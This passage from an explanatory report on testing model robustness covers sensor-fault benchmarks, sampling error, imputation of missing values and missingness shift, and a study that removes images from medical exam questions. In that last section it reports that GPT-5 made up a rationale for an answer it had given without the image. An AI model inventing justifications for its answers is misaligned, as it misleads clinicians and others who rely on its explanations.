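| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

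The index ranks the cancer-deaths model as the most robust, although its error doubles with the least noise. The heart disease model ranks fourth, even though its error never doubles in the tested range. The index ranks them this way because it discards *a* and *d* and compares only the shapes of the curves. It measures how late a model's error rises toward its own ceiling, however high that ceiling is. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point as the practical limit for the two small data sets, which is sensible because the cancer-deaths model's error is already 17.6 times its clean value by the knee.

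Even the doubling point needs to be reported with the clean error. The digit model's clean error is 0.014, so its doubled error is 0.028, only about a quarter of the heart disease model's clean error of 0.106.

### SensorFault-Bench

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents SensorFault-Bench, which tests models that forecast from sensor readings. Two of its eight faults involve missing inputs. The benchmark reports error on clean inputs alongside error under faults and the ratio between them.

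The benchmark has four data sets: air pollution in Beijing, the power output of a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer, and road traffic from 862 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each model receives the last 96 hours of readings. It forecasts one quantity six hours ahead for Beijing and the turbine, and every sensor's readings 96 hours ahead for the transformer and the traffic. The faults alter only the readings the model receives, so the correct forecast stays the same.

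| Fault | Effect on the readings | At severity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds a constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Shrinks the signal | To 25% of its size |
| Noise | Adds random error | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | Adds one false jump per sensor | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Slows down half of the record | 5 times slower |
| Time compression | Speeds up half of the record | 10 times faster |
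| Stuck sensor | Repeats the last good reading | 95 of the 96 hours |
| Missing data | Removes all sensors at once and fills the gap with their last readings | 48 of the 96 hours |

Missing data affects every sensor at any severity above zero. The other faults start with one sensor and reach half of them at severity 1. Windmann and colleagues draw the severity uniformly from 0 to 1 for each of 10,000 test cases, then calculate the degradation for each fault *p* and take the largest:

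$$D_p = \frac{\text{MSE under fault } p}{\text{clean MSE}}, \qquad D_w = \max_p D_p$$

A degradation of 2 means that the fault doubles the squared error. Taking the maximum means that one damaging fault still determines the score when the other seven are harmless. Each *D_p* is already an average over severities, though, so the maximum doesn't pick out the worst severity. If a fault had no effect up to severity 0.8 and tripled the squared error beyond that, its degradation would be only 1.4.

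These are the results for the traffic data. The last column gives each model's error under the fault that hurts it most.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Worst degradation | Error under worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST (transformer) | **0.453** | 1.676 | 0.759 |
| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.575 | 1.265 | **0.728** |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained general model) | 0.602 | 1.911 | 1.150 |
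| TSMixer (simple neural network) | 0.631 | 1.290 | 0.814 |
| DLinear (linear model) | 0.684 | **1.177** | 0.806 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.726 | 1.284 | 0.932 |
| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.210 | 1.537 |

A different forecaster leads in each column. If the benchmark averaged degradation over the eight faults instead of taking the maximum, the GRU would come first, so four of the seven forecasters lead on some reasonable score. The ranking also depends on the measure in the turbine data, where ModernTCN has the lowest clean error and the GRU has the lowest error under its worst fault. On the Beijing data, the GRU has the lowest error on both measures.

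The transformer data show that degradation can mislead when reported without the clean error and the worst-fault error. The GRU has the lowest degradation there, at 1.064, but its clean error of 0.664 is higher than DLinear's error under its worst fault, 0.548. The ratio also depends on how easy the clean task is. When DLinear forecasts only the transformer's oil temperature, its worst fault raises the error from 0.106 to 0.188 at 96 hours and from 0.018 to 0.112 at six hours. The increases are similar, but the degradation is 1.77 at 96 hours and 6.19 at six hours.

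Chronos-2 can forecast new kinds of data without further training. It has the largest degradation of any model on the transformer and traffic data, both times because of stuck sensors. On the traffic data it ranks third by error on clean inputs but sixth under its worst fault. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 may treat a stuck sensor as a quiet period, since nothing in the input marks the fault, but they haven't tested this. On the other two data sets its degradation is low, but its clean forecasts are about as good as, or slightly worse than, repeating the last reading.

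Stuck sensors or missing data are the worst fault for all seven forecasters on both the transformer and the traffic data. On the Beijing and turbine data, the worst fault is usually noise. Part of the reason may be that missing data is the only fault that removes every sensor. The worst fault also changes to noise or attenuation for every model when the task is to forecast only the transformer's oil temperature 96 hours ahead, instead of all seven readings. The benchmark fills each gap without marking it in the model's input, so it doesn't show how well a forecaster would do if the input marked which readings were missing.

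Windmann and colleagues tried seven methods of making the forecasters more robust, and none helped consistently. Training on inputs altered to confuse the model reduced average degradation by 0.136 on the Beijing data and 0.059 on the turbine data, had no effect on the transformer data, and slightly increased degradation on the traffic data. Training on a separate set of simulated faults gave the largest average reduction on the traffic data, 0.025, but this came entirely from PatchTST, and the other four forecasters got slightly worse on average. RevIN, which rescales each input by its own recent mean and spread, lowered clean error on the transformer and traffic data but increased average degradation on all four data sets, which a developer checking only clean error would have missed.

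Versions of the same model can also have similar clean error but very different degradation. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the Beijing data three times from different random starting points. Clean error barely changed between runs, but degradation was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. In the second run, 14 versions had validation errors within 3% of the best, and their degradation ranged from 1.28 to 3.46. The benchmark's rules selected the version with the lowest validation error, which had a degradation of 3.46.

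The choice of severities matters less here, but it still changes some results. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, lowering the average severity from a half to a third, the same models still had the lowest degradation on all four data sets, but PatchTST replaced ModernTCN as the model with the lowest error under faults on the traffic data. They test only one fault at a time and present the benchmark as a way to screen models before checking them against faults recorded in the intended system.

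### Sampling error

Every point on a curve is an estimate from a limited number of inputs. If a model gets a share *p̂* of *n* inputs right, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If a model answers 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, it runs from 88% to 92%. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many inputs.

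A comparison between two severities is more precise when the tester uses the same inputs for both. Suppose a model classifies 92 of 100 patients correctly with complete records and 86 of the same 100 after the tester deletes a blood test. If the deletion changes seven classifications from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the standard error of the six-point drop is about 2.8 points. With a separate sample of 100 patients for each condition, it would be about 4.4 points, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

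For a more complicated score such as degradation, testers can calculate the interval with the bootstrap. They draw a random sample from the test results, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. On the turbine data, the GRU's worst degradation of 1.064 has an interval from 1.056 to 1.072. This reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test cases for one trained model. Such an interval would not have predicted PatchTST's jump from 1.38 to 3.46, which came from retraining.

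### The false weak cell

A map contains many estimates, and people tend to look at the lowest one. Suppose a map has three axes with six severities each, making 216 cells, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every cell. The map should be flat, but if the tester uses a fresh sample of 100 inputs for each cell, the lowest measured accuracy will most likely be 81% or 82%. With a threshold of 85%, about nine cells will appear to be low-robustness regions.

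The usual confidence interval doesn't prevent this mistake. For a cell that scores 81%, it runs from 72% to 87%, which excludes the true value of 90%. The formula assumes that the tester chose the cell before seeing the results, but here the tester chose it because its score was the lowest of 216. Even when the lowest-scoring cell really is weak, its score usually makes it look weaker than it is, because bad luck helped make that score the lowest.

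The worst fault in SensorFault-Bench is the one with the most extreme of several estimates, so it can change when the test cases do. When Windmann and colleagues redrew the 10,000 test cases for the Beijing data, the worst fault changed for three of the seven forecasters. The broader type of fault changed less.

Testers often reuse the same 100 inputs in every cell. The cells' scores then tend to be too high or too low together, so there are usually fewer isolated false alarms, but an unlucky choice of inputs can lower scores across the whole map.

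One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of cells. A 5% chance for the whole map becomes 0.023% for each of the 216 cells. With 100 inputs per cell, a cell would then have to score 77% or lower before the tester could conclude that its true accuracy is below 90%. A cell with a true accuracy of 80% would score that low only about a quarter of the time, so the tester would miss most weaknesses of that size.

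Retesting suspected cells on new data usually works better. Suppose the tester shortlists every cell that scores 85% or lower. The shortlist will include a cell with a true accuracy of 80% about 92% of the time, but it will also include about 16 cells with a true accuracy of 90%. The tester then runs 400 new inputs in each shortlisted cell and keeps only the cells that score 85% or lower again. The weak cell almost always stays on the list, while the chance that at least one of the other 16 stays is about 2%. Retesting those 16 cells takes 6,400 runs on top of the original 21,600.

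The second estimate has to use only the new inputs. If a cell with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81% by chance on its first 100 inputs and 90% on another 100, pooling them gives 85.5%, which still includes half of the original 9-point error.

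## How does a missing input change a prediction?

A blank field deprives the model of information and makes the software fill in a substitute value, because most models need a number in every field. The substitute can harm the prediction more than the loss of information does. Both effects are easiest to follow in models with named fields, such as a clinical risk score that combines a patient's age, blood pressure and test results.

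### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

Suppose half the patients at a clinic have a disease. Test A gives the right result for 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, and test B for 80% of each group. Within each group, the tests err independently, so a wrong result from A doesn't make a wrong result from B any more likely.

When the two tests disagree, A is more likely to be right. If A is positive and B is negative, the chance of disease is

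$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

When both results are available, the best rule is therefore to follow A, which is right for 90% of patients. When A is missing, the best rule is to follow B, which is right for 80%.

Now suppose the clinic's software fills in a missing A as "negative", and the model treats this as a real result. Even when B is positive, the model calculates only a 31% chance of disease. It predicts "healthy" for everyone and is right half the time. The loss has two parts:

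$$\underbrace{90 - 50}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(90 - 80)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{(80 - 50)}_{\text{avoidable}}$$

Ten points of the loss come from not having the test, and no model could recover them. The other 30 come from how the software handled the missing value.

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, define the best possible prediction from an incomplete record as

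$$\tilde f(x_{\text{obs}}, m) = E\,[\,Y \mid X_{\text{obs}} = x_{\text{obs}},\; M = m\,]$$

Here *Y* is the outcome, *X_obs* is the values that are present, and *M* records which fields are missing. The formula gives the average outcome among patients with the same values present and the same fields blank. Nobody knows this function for a real disease, but a tester can put a lower limit on the avoidable loss by training a new model on the remaining fields. If the new model scores 78% and the deployed one 60%, at least 18 points of the loss were avoidable, subject to sampling error.

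### Patterns of absence

If each of *d* fields can be present or missing, there are 2^*d* patterns of missing fields, and each can need its own prediction rule. Two fields give four patterns. The early-warning score for hospital patients in *Preserving Informative Presence* has 13 optional inputs, which give 8,192 patterns. Exactly six inputs are missing in 1,716 of them.

At the two-test clinic, the best possible accuracy depends on which test is missing, even when the missing rate is the same. Losing either test gives a missing rate of 50%, but accuracy can reach 90% without test B and only 80% without test A.

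In *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features*, Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in graph neural networks. These networks classify linked items, such as the sensors in a power grid, using data from each item and its neighbours. The researchers plotted each method's F1 score (from 0 to 1, combining misses and false alarms) against the missing rate and took the area under the curve. On the electrical data, a method called FairAC scored 0.86 when the deletions fell evenly across fields, but 0.58 when they fell mostly on the most informative fields at the same overall rates.

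The choice of data can also make a missing rate look harmless. In Cora, a standard benchmark of research papers in which each field records whether a word appears, 98.7% of the entries are zero. Ferrini and colleagues found that every method they tested looked robust on Cora and two similar benchmarks until 85% to 90% of the entries were missing. Nearly all the deleted entries in such data are zeros, so deleting them removes little information. On four data sets with few zeros, performance generally dropped at much lower missing rates.

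A tester can instead chart the patterns of missing fields that occur in the system's logs. Fields often go missing together because one blood sample produces several results, so a manageable number of patterns may cover most patients.

### Why a value is missing

The right prediction for a record with a missing value can depend on the missingness mechanism, the process that left the value blank. Researchers usually divide these mechanisms into three kinds, a division that grew out of the statistician Donald Rubin's work in 1976.

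| Mechanism | Whether a value is missing depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the data | A courier drops a rack of blood samples |
| Missing at random | Only values that are present | A clinic records everyone's age and runs a heart test only on patients over 50 |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself, or something else that nobody recorded | Heavier patients are less willing to report their weight |

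"Missing at random" means that, among patients of the same age, whether the test is missing is unrelated to what its result would have been. The name is confusing because a rule about age isn't random.

For prediction, it also matters whether an input's absence depends on the outcome. If doctors ordered test A for every sick patient and no healthy one, a model could reach 100% accuracy just from whether the result is missing, compared with at most 90% from complete records. Ferrini and colleagues prove that deleting inputs can add information only when their absence depends on the outcome in a way that the complete inputs don't explain.

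Most tests delete values completely at random, which is easy to program but can give the wrong ranking of methods. Ferrini and colleagues compared ten methods on their synthetic data. One called GOODIE came first when values were missing completely at random, but last when the values most informative about an item's class were the most likely to be missing.

### What goes into the gap

*Imputation* fills a gap with an estimated or default value. Software can also leave the gap and change how the model uses the record. The table shows how common ways of handling gaps would perform at the two-test clinic if nobody had a result for A.

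| Treatment | What happens when A is missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | A becomes "negative", so the model always predicts "healthy" | 50% |
| Average value | A becomes halfway between positive and negative, so a logistic regression follows B | 80% |
| Model-based imputation | A second model predicts A from B, so the prediction follows B | 80% |
| Missing-value indicator | A yes-or-no flag marks the blank, and a model trained on random blanks follows B | 80% |
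| Tree routing | The patient goes down both branches of a decision tree that uses only A, which amounts to a coin toss | 50% |
| Separate model | A model trained on B alone takes over | 80% |

Filling in a default value works well if the missing result would have been close to the default, as is often the case when doctors skip tests on patients who seem well. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, over 80% of the patients who stayed stable had no lactate or pH result, against about 7% of those who deteriorated. The early-warning score reuses a patient's last known result, or fills in a normal value if there isn't one. Its AUROC was 0.918, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

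The researchers then replaced the normal values with random draws from around the average of the measured results, and the AUROC fell to 0.883. With MICE, a method that predicts each missing value from the other fields, it fell to 0.827. The random draws did worse than normal values even though they used separate averages for patients who later deteriorated and patients who didn't, which no hospital could know in advance. The AUROC probably fell because measured results come mostly from patients doctors were worried about, so using them to fill a healthy patient's blanks makes that patient look sicker. The average risk score of stable patients rose from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the score.

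Filling in normal values could work poorly if a laboratory failure removed everyone's tests, including those of sick patients. The same study came close to testing this by deleting everything except age and five vital signs, and the AUROC fell only to 0.896. Most of the useful information was apparently in the vital signs. A separate model trained on only those inputs scored just 0.831, so training a new model on the remaining fields doesn't always show how much of the loss was avoidable.

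A default value can also hide that an input is missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider that tested 121,329 adults for COVID-19 and had 40.5% of them recorded as vaccinated. Between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose, many of them probably at pharmacies or stadiums that didn't report to the provider. The records didn't distinguish "not vaccinated" from "no information".

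*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) shows that the average value is the best possible fill in the simplest case, a linear model with one field that is missing completely at random. The average is wrong if the highest values are the ones that go missing. For example, if a field's values spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the top fifth is always missing, the values present average 40 but the missing ones average 90. A more flexible model can learn to correct for the bad fill, but it needs many more training records.

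Even when the values are missing at random, filling in the average can be worse than ignoring the patient's record altogether. In an example adapted from Zhou and colleagues, the outcome is

$$Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = -3X_1 + \text{other variation}$$

where *X₁*, the noise and the other variation are independent, average zero and have a variance of 1. With both fields, the model's mean squared error is 1. If *X₁* is missing and the software fills in its average, zero, the error is 10. Always guessing the average outcome would give an error of only 2. Most of the variation in *X₂* merely offsets *X₁*, so without *X₁* the model gives *X₂* far too much weight. A model refitted on *X₂* alone cuts its weight from 1 to 0.1 and has an error of 1.9.

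*Model-based imputation* needs the other fields to predict the missing one well. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) gives an example where it fails because the missing field, A, is unrelated to the other field, B. A has three possible values. Among cases with B = 1, the outcome is positive 80% of the time if A = 2 and 10% of the time otherwise. The software fills in 2 because it is the most common value, at 40% of cases, and so predicts "positive" for all of these cases, which is right only 38% of the time. Averaging over the possible values of A leads to "negative", which is right 62% of the time.

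C4.5, a program for building decision trees, does that averaging by sending a case with a missing value down every branch and weighting the results. This method fails when fields are redundant. If A and B carry the same information, the tree may use only A, so it can't use B when A is missing. Similarly, the tree at the two-test clinic drops B because B never changes the decision when A is present.

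### A separate model for each pattern

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared these treatments with a third, a reduced-feature model trained on the same records with the missing columns removed. On 15 data sets, they trained decision trees on complete data, then deleted the fields that each tree used in its top two levels. On average, accuracy fell by 3.8% with reduced-feature models, 8.7% with predicted values and 13.0% with C4.5's branching. Reduced-feature models beat predicted values on 14 of the 15 data sets and branching on 13.

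The difference in accuracy could be large. On one data set, reduced-feature models lost less than 1% of their accuracy, while models given predicted values lost 11%. With logistic regression instead of trees, reduced-feature models were more accurate on all 15 data sets. They were also more accurate on four business data sets with naturally missing values, but by only 0.5% to 3.4%. A smaller difference is to be expected there, because the controlled tests deliberately deleted important fields, while naturally missing values are often in fields that matter little.

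The drawback is that each pattern of missing fields needs its own model. For a data set with eight fields, building models for all 256 patterns took over half an hour on the computers of the time, while building eight models that each left out one field took about a minute. When three fields were missing, combining those simpler models improved accuracy by an average of 3.3% over a single model with imputation, compared with 5.3% for the full set of models. Another compromise is to multiply how often each pattern occurs by the accuracy its model would add, and store models only for the patterns with the highest results. A tester could use the same calculation to decide which patterns to test first.

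Hospitals also need a method that fits into their records software. Sun, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the implementation challenge of risk prediction model*, obtain the coefficients for each smaller model by adding a correction to those of the original model. Dropping a term without this correction leaves coefficients that were estimated with the term included.

Asking for the missing value may be better than any of these treatments, but it isn't always possible. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a system that calculated the risk of postoperative nausea while the patient was under anaesthetic, when the doctor could no longer supply missing values. The paper recommends estimating the missing value from the patient's other data rather than omitting the predictor or using the overall average.

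### Accurate filling and accurate prediction

A better guess at a missing value doesn't necessarily lead to a better prediction. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that, for almost any way of filling gaps, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the filled data approaches the best possible predictions as the number of training records grows. This holds for every missingness mechanism.

The proof works because a model can tell from the filled values which fields were missing. If records have three numerical fields and a fixed rule fills in the missing one, all records missing the same field lie on one surface in three-dimensional space. Records missing a different field lie on a different surface, and the surfaces usually overlap very little, so a flexible model can learn a separate rule for each. This fails when a missing yes-or-no test result is filled with "negative", because the filled record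 then looks exactly like one with a real negative result.

The theorem applies only with unlimited training data. It also requires the model to be trained on data with the missing values filled in, so it doesn't cover a model that first receives missing values after deployment. With limited data, the method of filling them in matters because some methods leave a much more complicated function to learn.

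Even a perfect estimate of the missing value can mislead a model built for complete data. Suppose risk rises when a measurement is either too high or too low, so that risk is *x*², where *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best estimate of a missing *x* is 0, and the model then predicts a risk of 0, but the average risk of these patients is 1. For smooth functions of one missing field, the size of this mistake is roughly

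$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{curvature of the function} \times \text{variance of the missing value}$$

A linear model doesn't have this error because it has no curvature. For other models, Le Morvan and colleagues recommend learning how to fill in missing inputs and how to make the prediction together.

Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, used a method that fills in missing values with a standard imputation method, then adjusts them to improve the classifier's predictions. They found only a weak relationship between how accurately a method restored the missing values and how well the classifier then performed, with rank correlations of about 0.16 to 0.32, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A developer who chooses an imputation method by its reconstruction error could easily choose one that leads to worse predictions than another would.

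### When the reason for a blank changes

Suppose doctors at the two-test clinic usually skip test A for patients who look well. In the training data, A is missing for 10% of the sick and 50% of the healthy, so a missing result is evidence of health. Out of every 100 patients, 30 have no result for A, and 25 of them are healthy. Even a positive B raises the chance of disease to only 44% for patients without A. A model with a missing-value indicator therefore learns to predict "healthy" whenever A is missing. This is the best rule for the training data, and the model's overall accuracy is 88%.

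Then the laboratory breaks down and nobody has a result for A. Half of these patients are sick, but the model still predicts "healthy" for all of them and scores 50%. A model that followed B whenever A was missing would have scored 80%. In normal times it would score 87%, one point less than the model with the indicator. Losing a random 4% of the results the laboratory normally returns would be enough to make following B slightly better.

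Zhou and colleagues call this *missingness shift*. The mechanism that determines which values are missing changes between training and use, while the patients and their diseases stay the same. A new intake form, laboratory contract or treatment guideline could cause it. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) gives the example of an emergency department that skips a measurement in patients who seem stable and later makes it routine for everyone.

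Using a model can itself change what a missing input means. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* contrasts an algorithm that runs unseen in the records system with a printed score chart. Doctors may not know which inputs the hidden algorithm uses, so their habits may stay the same. A chart lists its inputs, which is likely to change what doctors measure and record, and a blank then no longer means what it did before.

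Whether a missingness indicator stays reliable when missing rates change depends on why the values are missing. Zhou and colleagues prove that if values are missing completely at random, or for reasons that depend only on fields that are always present, changing the missing rates doesn't change the best prediction for a given record with indicators. The model may still need more training on missingness patterns that used to be rare. The guarantee doesn't cover the two-test clinic because the blanks there depend on the disease itself.

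Without indicators of which values are missing, the best prediction can change even when values are missing completely at random. Zhou and colleagues suggest a correction for data in which blanks look like zeros. If the share of nonzero entries in a field is 60% in the training data and 30% in the new data, the developer deletes half of the nonzero training entries at random and retrains. This needs no labels for the new data. Deletion doesn't work when the training data have more gaps than the new data, because it can't restore entries. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that works in both cases.

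On synthetic data where two fields swapped missing rates of 90% and 10%, the formula reduced a linear model's error from 1.26 times that of always guessing the average to 0.19 times, close to the linear model's best achievable 0.18. The corrections didn't help on real data from two hospitals, where the task was to predict death within 48 hours. A model trained at one hospital had an AUROC of 0.593 at the other without correction, and 0.540 or 0.555 with it. The hospitals probably differed in more than their missing data, and doctors may have chosen tests according to how sick the patient was, either of which would violate the method's assumptions.

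### Recent tests of missingness shift

*MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) varied the share of missing values separately in training and in use on ten data sets. Its method, also called MIRRAMS, hides a further fifth of the inputs during training and teaches the model to give the same answer with and without them. The table compares the method's average AUROC with that of XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, when values are missing at random.

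| Missing in use | XGBoost, trained on complete data | XGBoost, trained with 15% missing | MIRRAMS, trained on complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.919 |
| 15% | 0.823 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 0.753 | 0.863 | 0.876 |

XGBoost sends a missing value down whichever branch worked better for missing values in training, so it can't learn where to send them from complete data. Training it with 15% of values missing closes about nine tenths of its gap to MIRRAMS at the 30% missing rate, and lowers its score on complete data by less than one point. Much of MIRRAMS's advantage over the first column may therefore come simply from training with missing values.

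MIRRAMS also has limits. *Data Language Models* (2026), which presents a competing model, trained it on complete data from 15 data sets and tested it with up to 70% of values missing at random. Its AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.812. Some of that fall must be unavoidable, but the test doesn't show how much.

Salvador and colleagues tested their method on 36 data sets, changing either how often values were missing or the mechanism that made them missing. When the rate changed, their method kept 82% of the accuracy possible with complete data, compared with 69% to 70% for five conventional imputation methods. When the mechanism changed, it kept 84%, compared with 70% to 72%. These losses include some that no method could avoid. At the two-test clinic without A, for example, even a perfect method would keep only 89%.

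How well their method did depended heavily on the size of the shift. With 30% of values missing in training and 70% in use, it beat the best conventional method by 11 points on average, even though they picked that conventional method with hindsight. With 10% missing in training and 30% in use, it lost by 1.5 points. It also tended to lose when the chance of a value being missing in use depended on other fields that were present. A developer who expects only small changes in the data may do just as well with a simpler method.

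Ferrini and colleagues trained models on data with half the values missing, mostly high ones. In most cases, the models did worse when tested with a quarter of the values missing completely at random than with half missing in the same way as in training. The test with fewer missing values was harder because the values were missing in a different pattern from the training data. Ranking the two tests by missing rate, on the assumption that more missing values are always worse, would have put them in the wrong order.

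A simple network with indicators was among the best methods under such shifts, although the researchers had expected indicators to be a weakness there, for much the same reason as at the two-test clinic. Indicators also helped on four tasks from large databases with natural gaps, where 9% to 24% of values were missing. For example, they reduced the average error in predicting the success of clinical trial sites from 0.424 to 0.375. On a nearly complete database, they made no clear difference. The clinic example therefore shows how indicators can go wrong, but it isn't evidence that they usually do harm.

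Removing the indicators doesn't reliably fix this either. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) predicts deaths in hospital from tests done in the first 24 hours. Its network also learns to predict which of 21 laboratory tests doctors order and when they order the next ones. This made it more robust when ordering habits changed, while models that ignored the ordering pattern got worse.

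Recording why a value is missing can help too. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) distinguishes tests that doctors thought unnecessary from results that went missing after a doctor ordered the test. Suppose the two-test clinic records this distinction, and the training data include some lost results. The model can then predict "healthy" when nobody ordered A, and follow B when A's result was lost. In an outage where doctors keep ordering tests as usual, its accuracy would be 81% instead of 50%.

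To find this kind of failure, a tester needs to delete the same field in at least two ways. One is to copy the blanks from past records, keeping track of which patients had them, and the other is to delete the field for everyone. The clinic's original model scores 88% with the copied blanks and 50% with the field deleted for everyone, so a map with a single "test A missing" axis would show only one of these results.

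## What happens when a whole image or sensor is removed?

Many models combine several *modalities*, or types of input, such as a photograph and a question, or readings from a dozen sensors. Losing a whole modality is like losing a blood test, except that the model loses more of its input.

### Ways to remove an input

With a chatbot, a tester can leave the image out of the prompt. Other models have a fixed slot for each modality that the tester has to fill. Common choices are zeros, an average, the last valid reading, or a *null token*, which marks an input as absent. Some networks also accept a mask that makes them ignore the slot.

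The choice of substitute matters because it can look like real data. An image made of zeros is a black photograph, and a zero from a current sensor normally means the current has stopped. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested models that forecast the behaviour of an experimental fusion reactor. When the last tenth of the readings was missing, filling the gap with zeros raised one model's error by 212%, while repeating the last valid reading raised it by 1.7%.

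The wording of the prompt matters too. A tester can tell a chatbot that no image is available, tell it to guess, or ask about "this image" with nothing attached. The last is closest to a failed upload, and the model has to detect the missing image without being told.

### Medical questions without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, known as NEJM and JAMA after the journals. Each question pairs a short description of a patient with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The table gives accuracy on 743 NEJM and 1,141 JAMA questions.

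| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% | 67.56% | 86.59% | 82.91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% | 65.01% | 84.84% | 74.93% |
| o3 | 80.89% | 67.03% | 84.75% | 82.65% |
| o4-mini | 75.91% | 66.49% | 80.46% | 78.44% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% | 37.28% | 69.94% | 68.89% |

These models are now old, so the results are more useful for learning how to read such tests than for judging current models. On JAMA, GPT-5 and Gemini are less than two points apart with the image and eight points apart without it. Of the five models, GPT-4o loses the least on JAMA and by far the most on NEJM.

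Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. A typical question might be just "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right on average.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.28% | 37.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.42% | 37.14% |
| o3 | 61.71% | 37.71% |
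| o4-mini | 58.86% | 33.71% |
| GPT-4o | 46.29% | 3.43% |

GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image. Random guessing would get 35 right on average, with a standard deviation of about five, so luck is not a plausible explanation. In one example, Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to explain an answer it had given without the image, and it made up a rationale.

GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the correct response when a question needs the missing image, so the lowest score in the table probably reflects the best behaviour. The prompts also told every model to reply with only an option, which discourages refusing. A tester can avoid treating refusals as errors by counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

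### Replaced options and swapped images

To find out where the correct guesses came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. These are GPT-5's results:

| Wrong options replaced | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing the wrong options with unrelated diagnoses makes the task easier when the image is present, because those diagnoses are easy to rule out, but accuracy without the image falls to chance. GPT-5's earlier advantage over chance without the image therefore depended on the original options. Question writers may have chosen wrong options that resemble the right one, so that the options together hint at the answer. GPT-5 may also have recognised the options from a published question in its training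 data. Replacing them removes both clues, so this test can't show which one the model used.

Reordering the same options had a less certain effect. GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on the position of the answer. However, it got eight more right with the image, which they accept could be random variation. Some of the drop could also be random, and o4-mini's score without the image didn't change.

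They also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown" so the models could abstain within the required format. Without the image, accuracy rose for four of the five models and fell for o3, from 37.7% to 34.3%. If GPT-5 had spread its wrong answers evenly and never chosen "Unknown", having one fewer wrong option would have raised its accuracy to about 45%. Its accuracy rose to 42.9%, so it probably chose "Unknown" rarely, if at all.

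In a final test with 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped each image for one that matched a different option, and changed the correct answer accordingly. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They attribute the drop to reliance on memorised links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used the new image in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read. Counting how many of the wrong answers repeat the original diagnosis would help separate these explanations.

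### What a small drop can mean

A model that loses little accuracy without the image looks robust, but there are several other explanations.

| Why accuracy barely falls | How a tester can check |
|---|---|
| The text and the image carry the same information | Show the image and options without the question. Accuracy should still be high. |
| The question never needed the image | Ask people to answer from the text alone. |
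| The options or wording give the answer away | Remove the question as well as the image, or replace the wrong options. |
| The model memorised the question | Write new questions that have never been online. |
| The model can't read the image anyway | Check whether accuracy with the image is much better than chance. |

Only the top row is good evidence that the model can cope when a camera or scanner fails. The small drops on JAMA seem to fit mostly in the second row, because the clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text. The last row may apply to DeepSeek-VL2, a weaker model in the same study. It lost only 7.9 points on NEJM, but it had scored just 33.2% with the images, on a slightly different set of questions.

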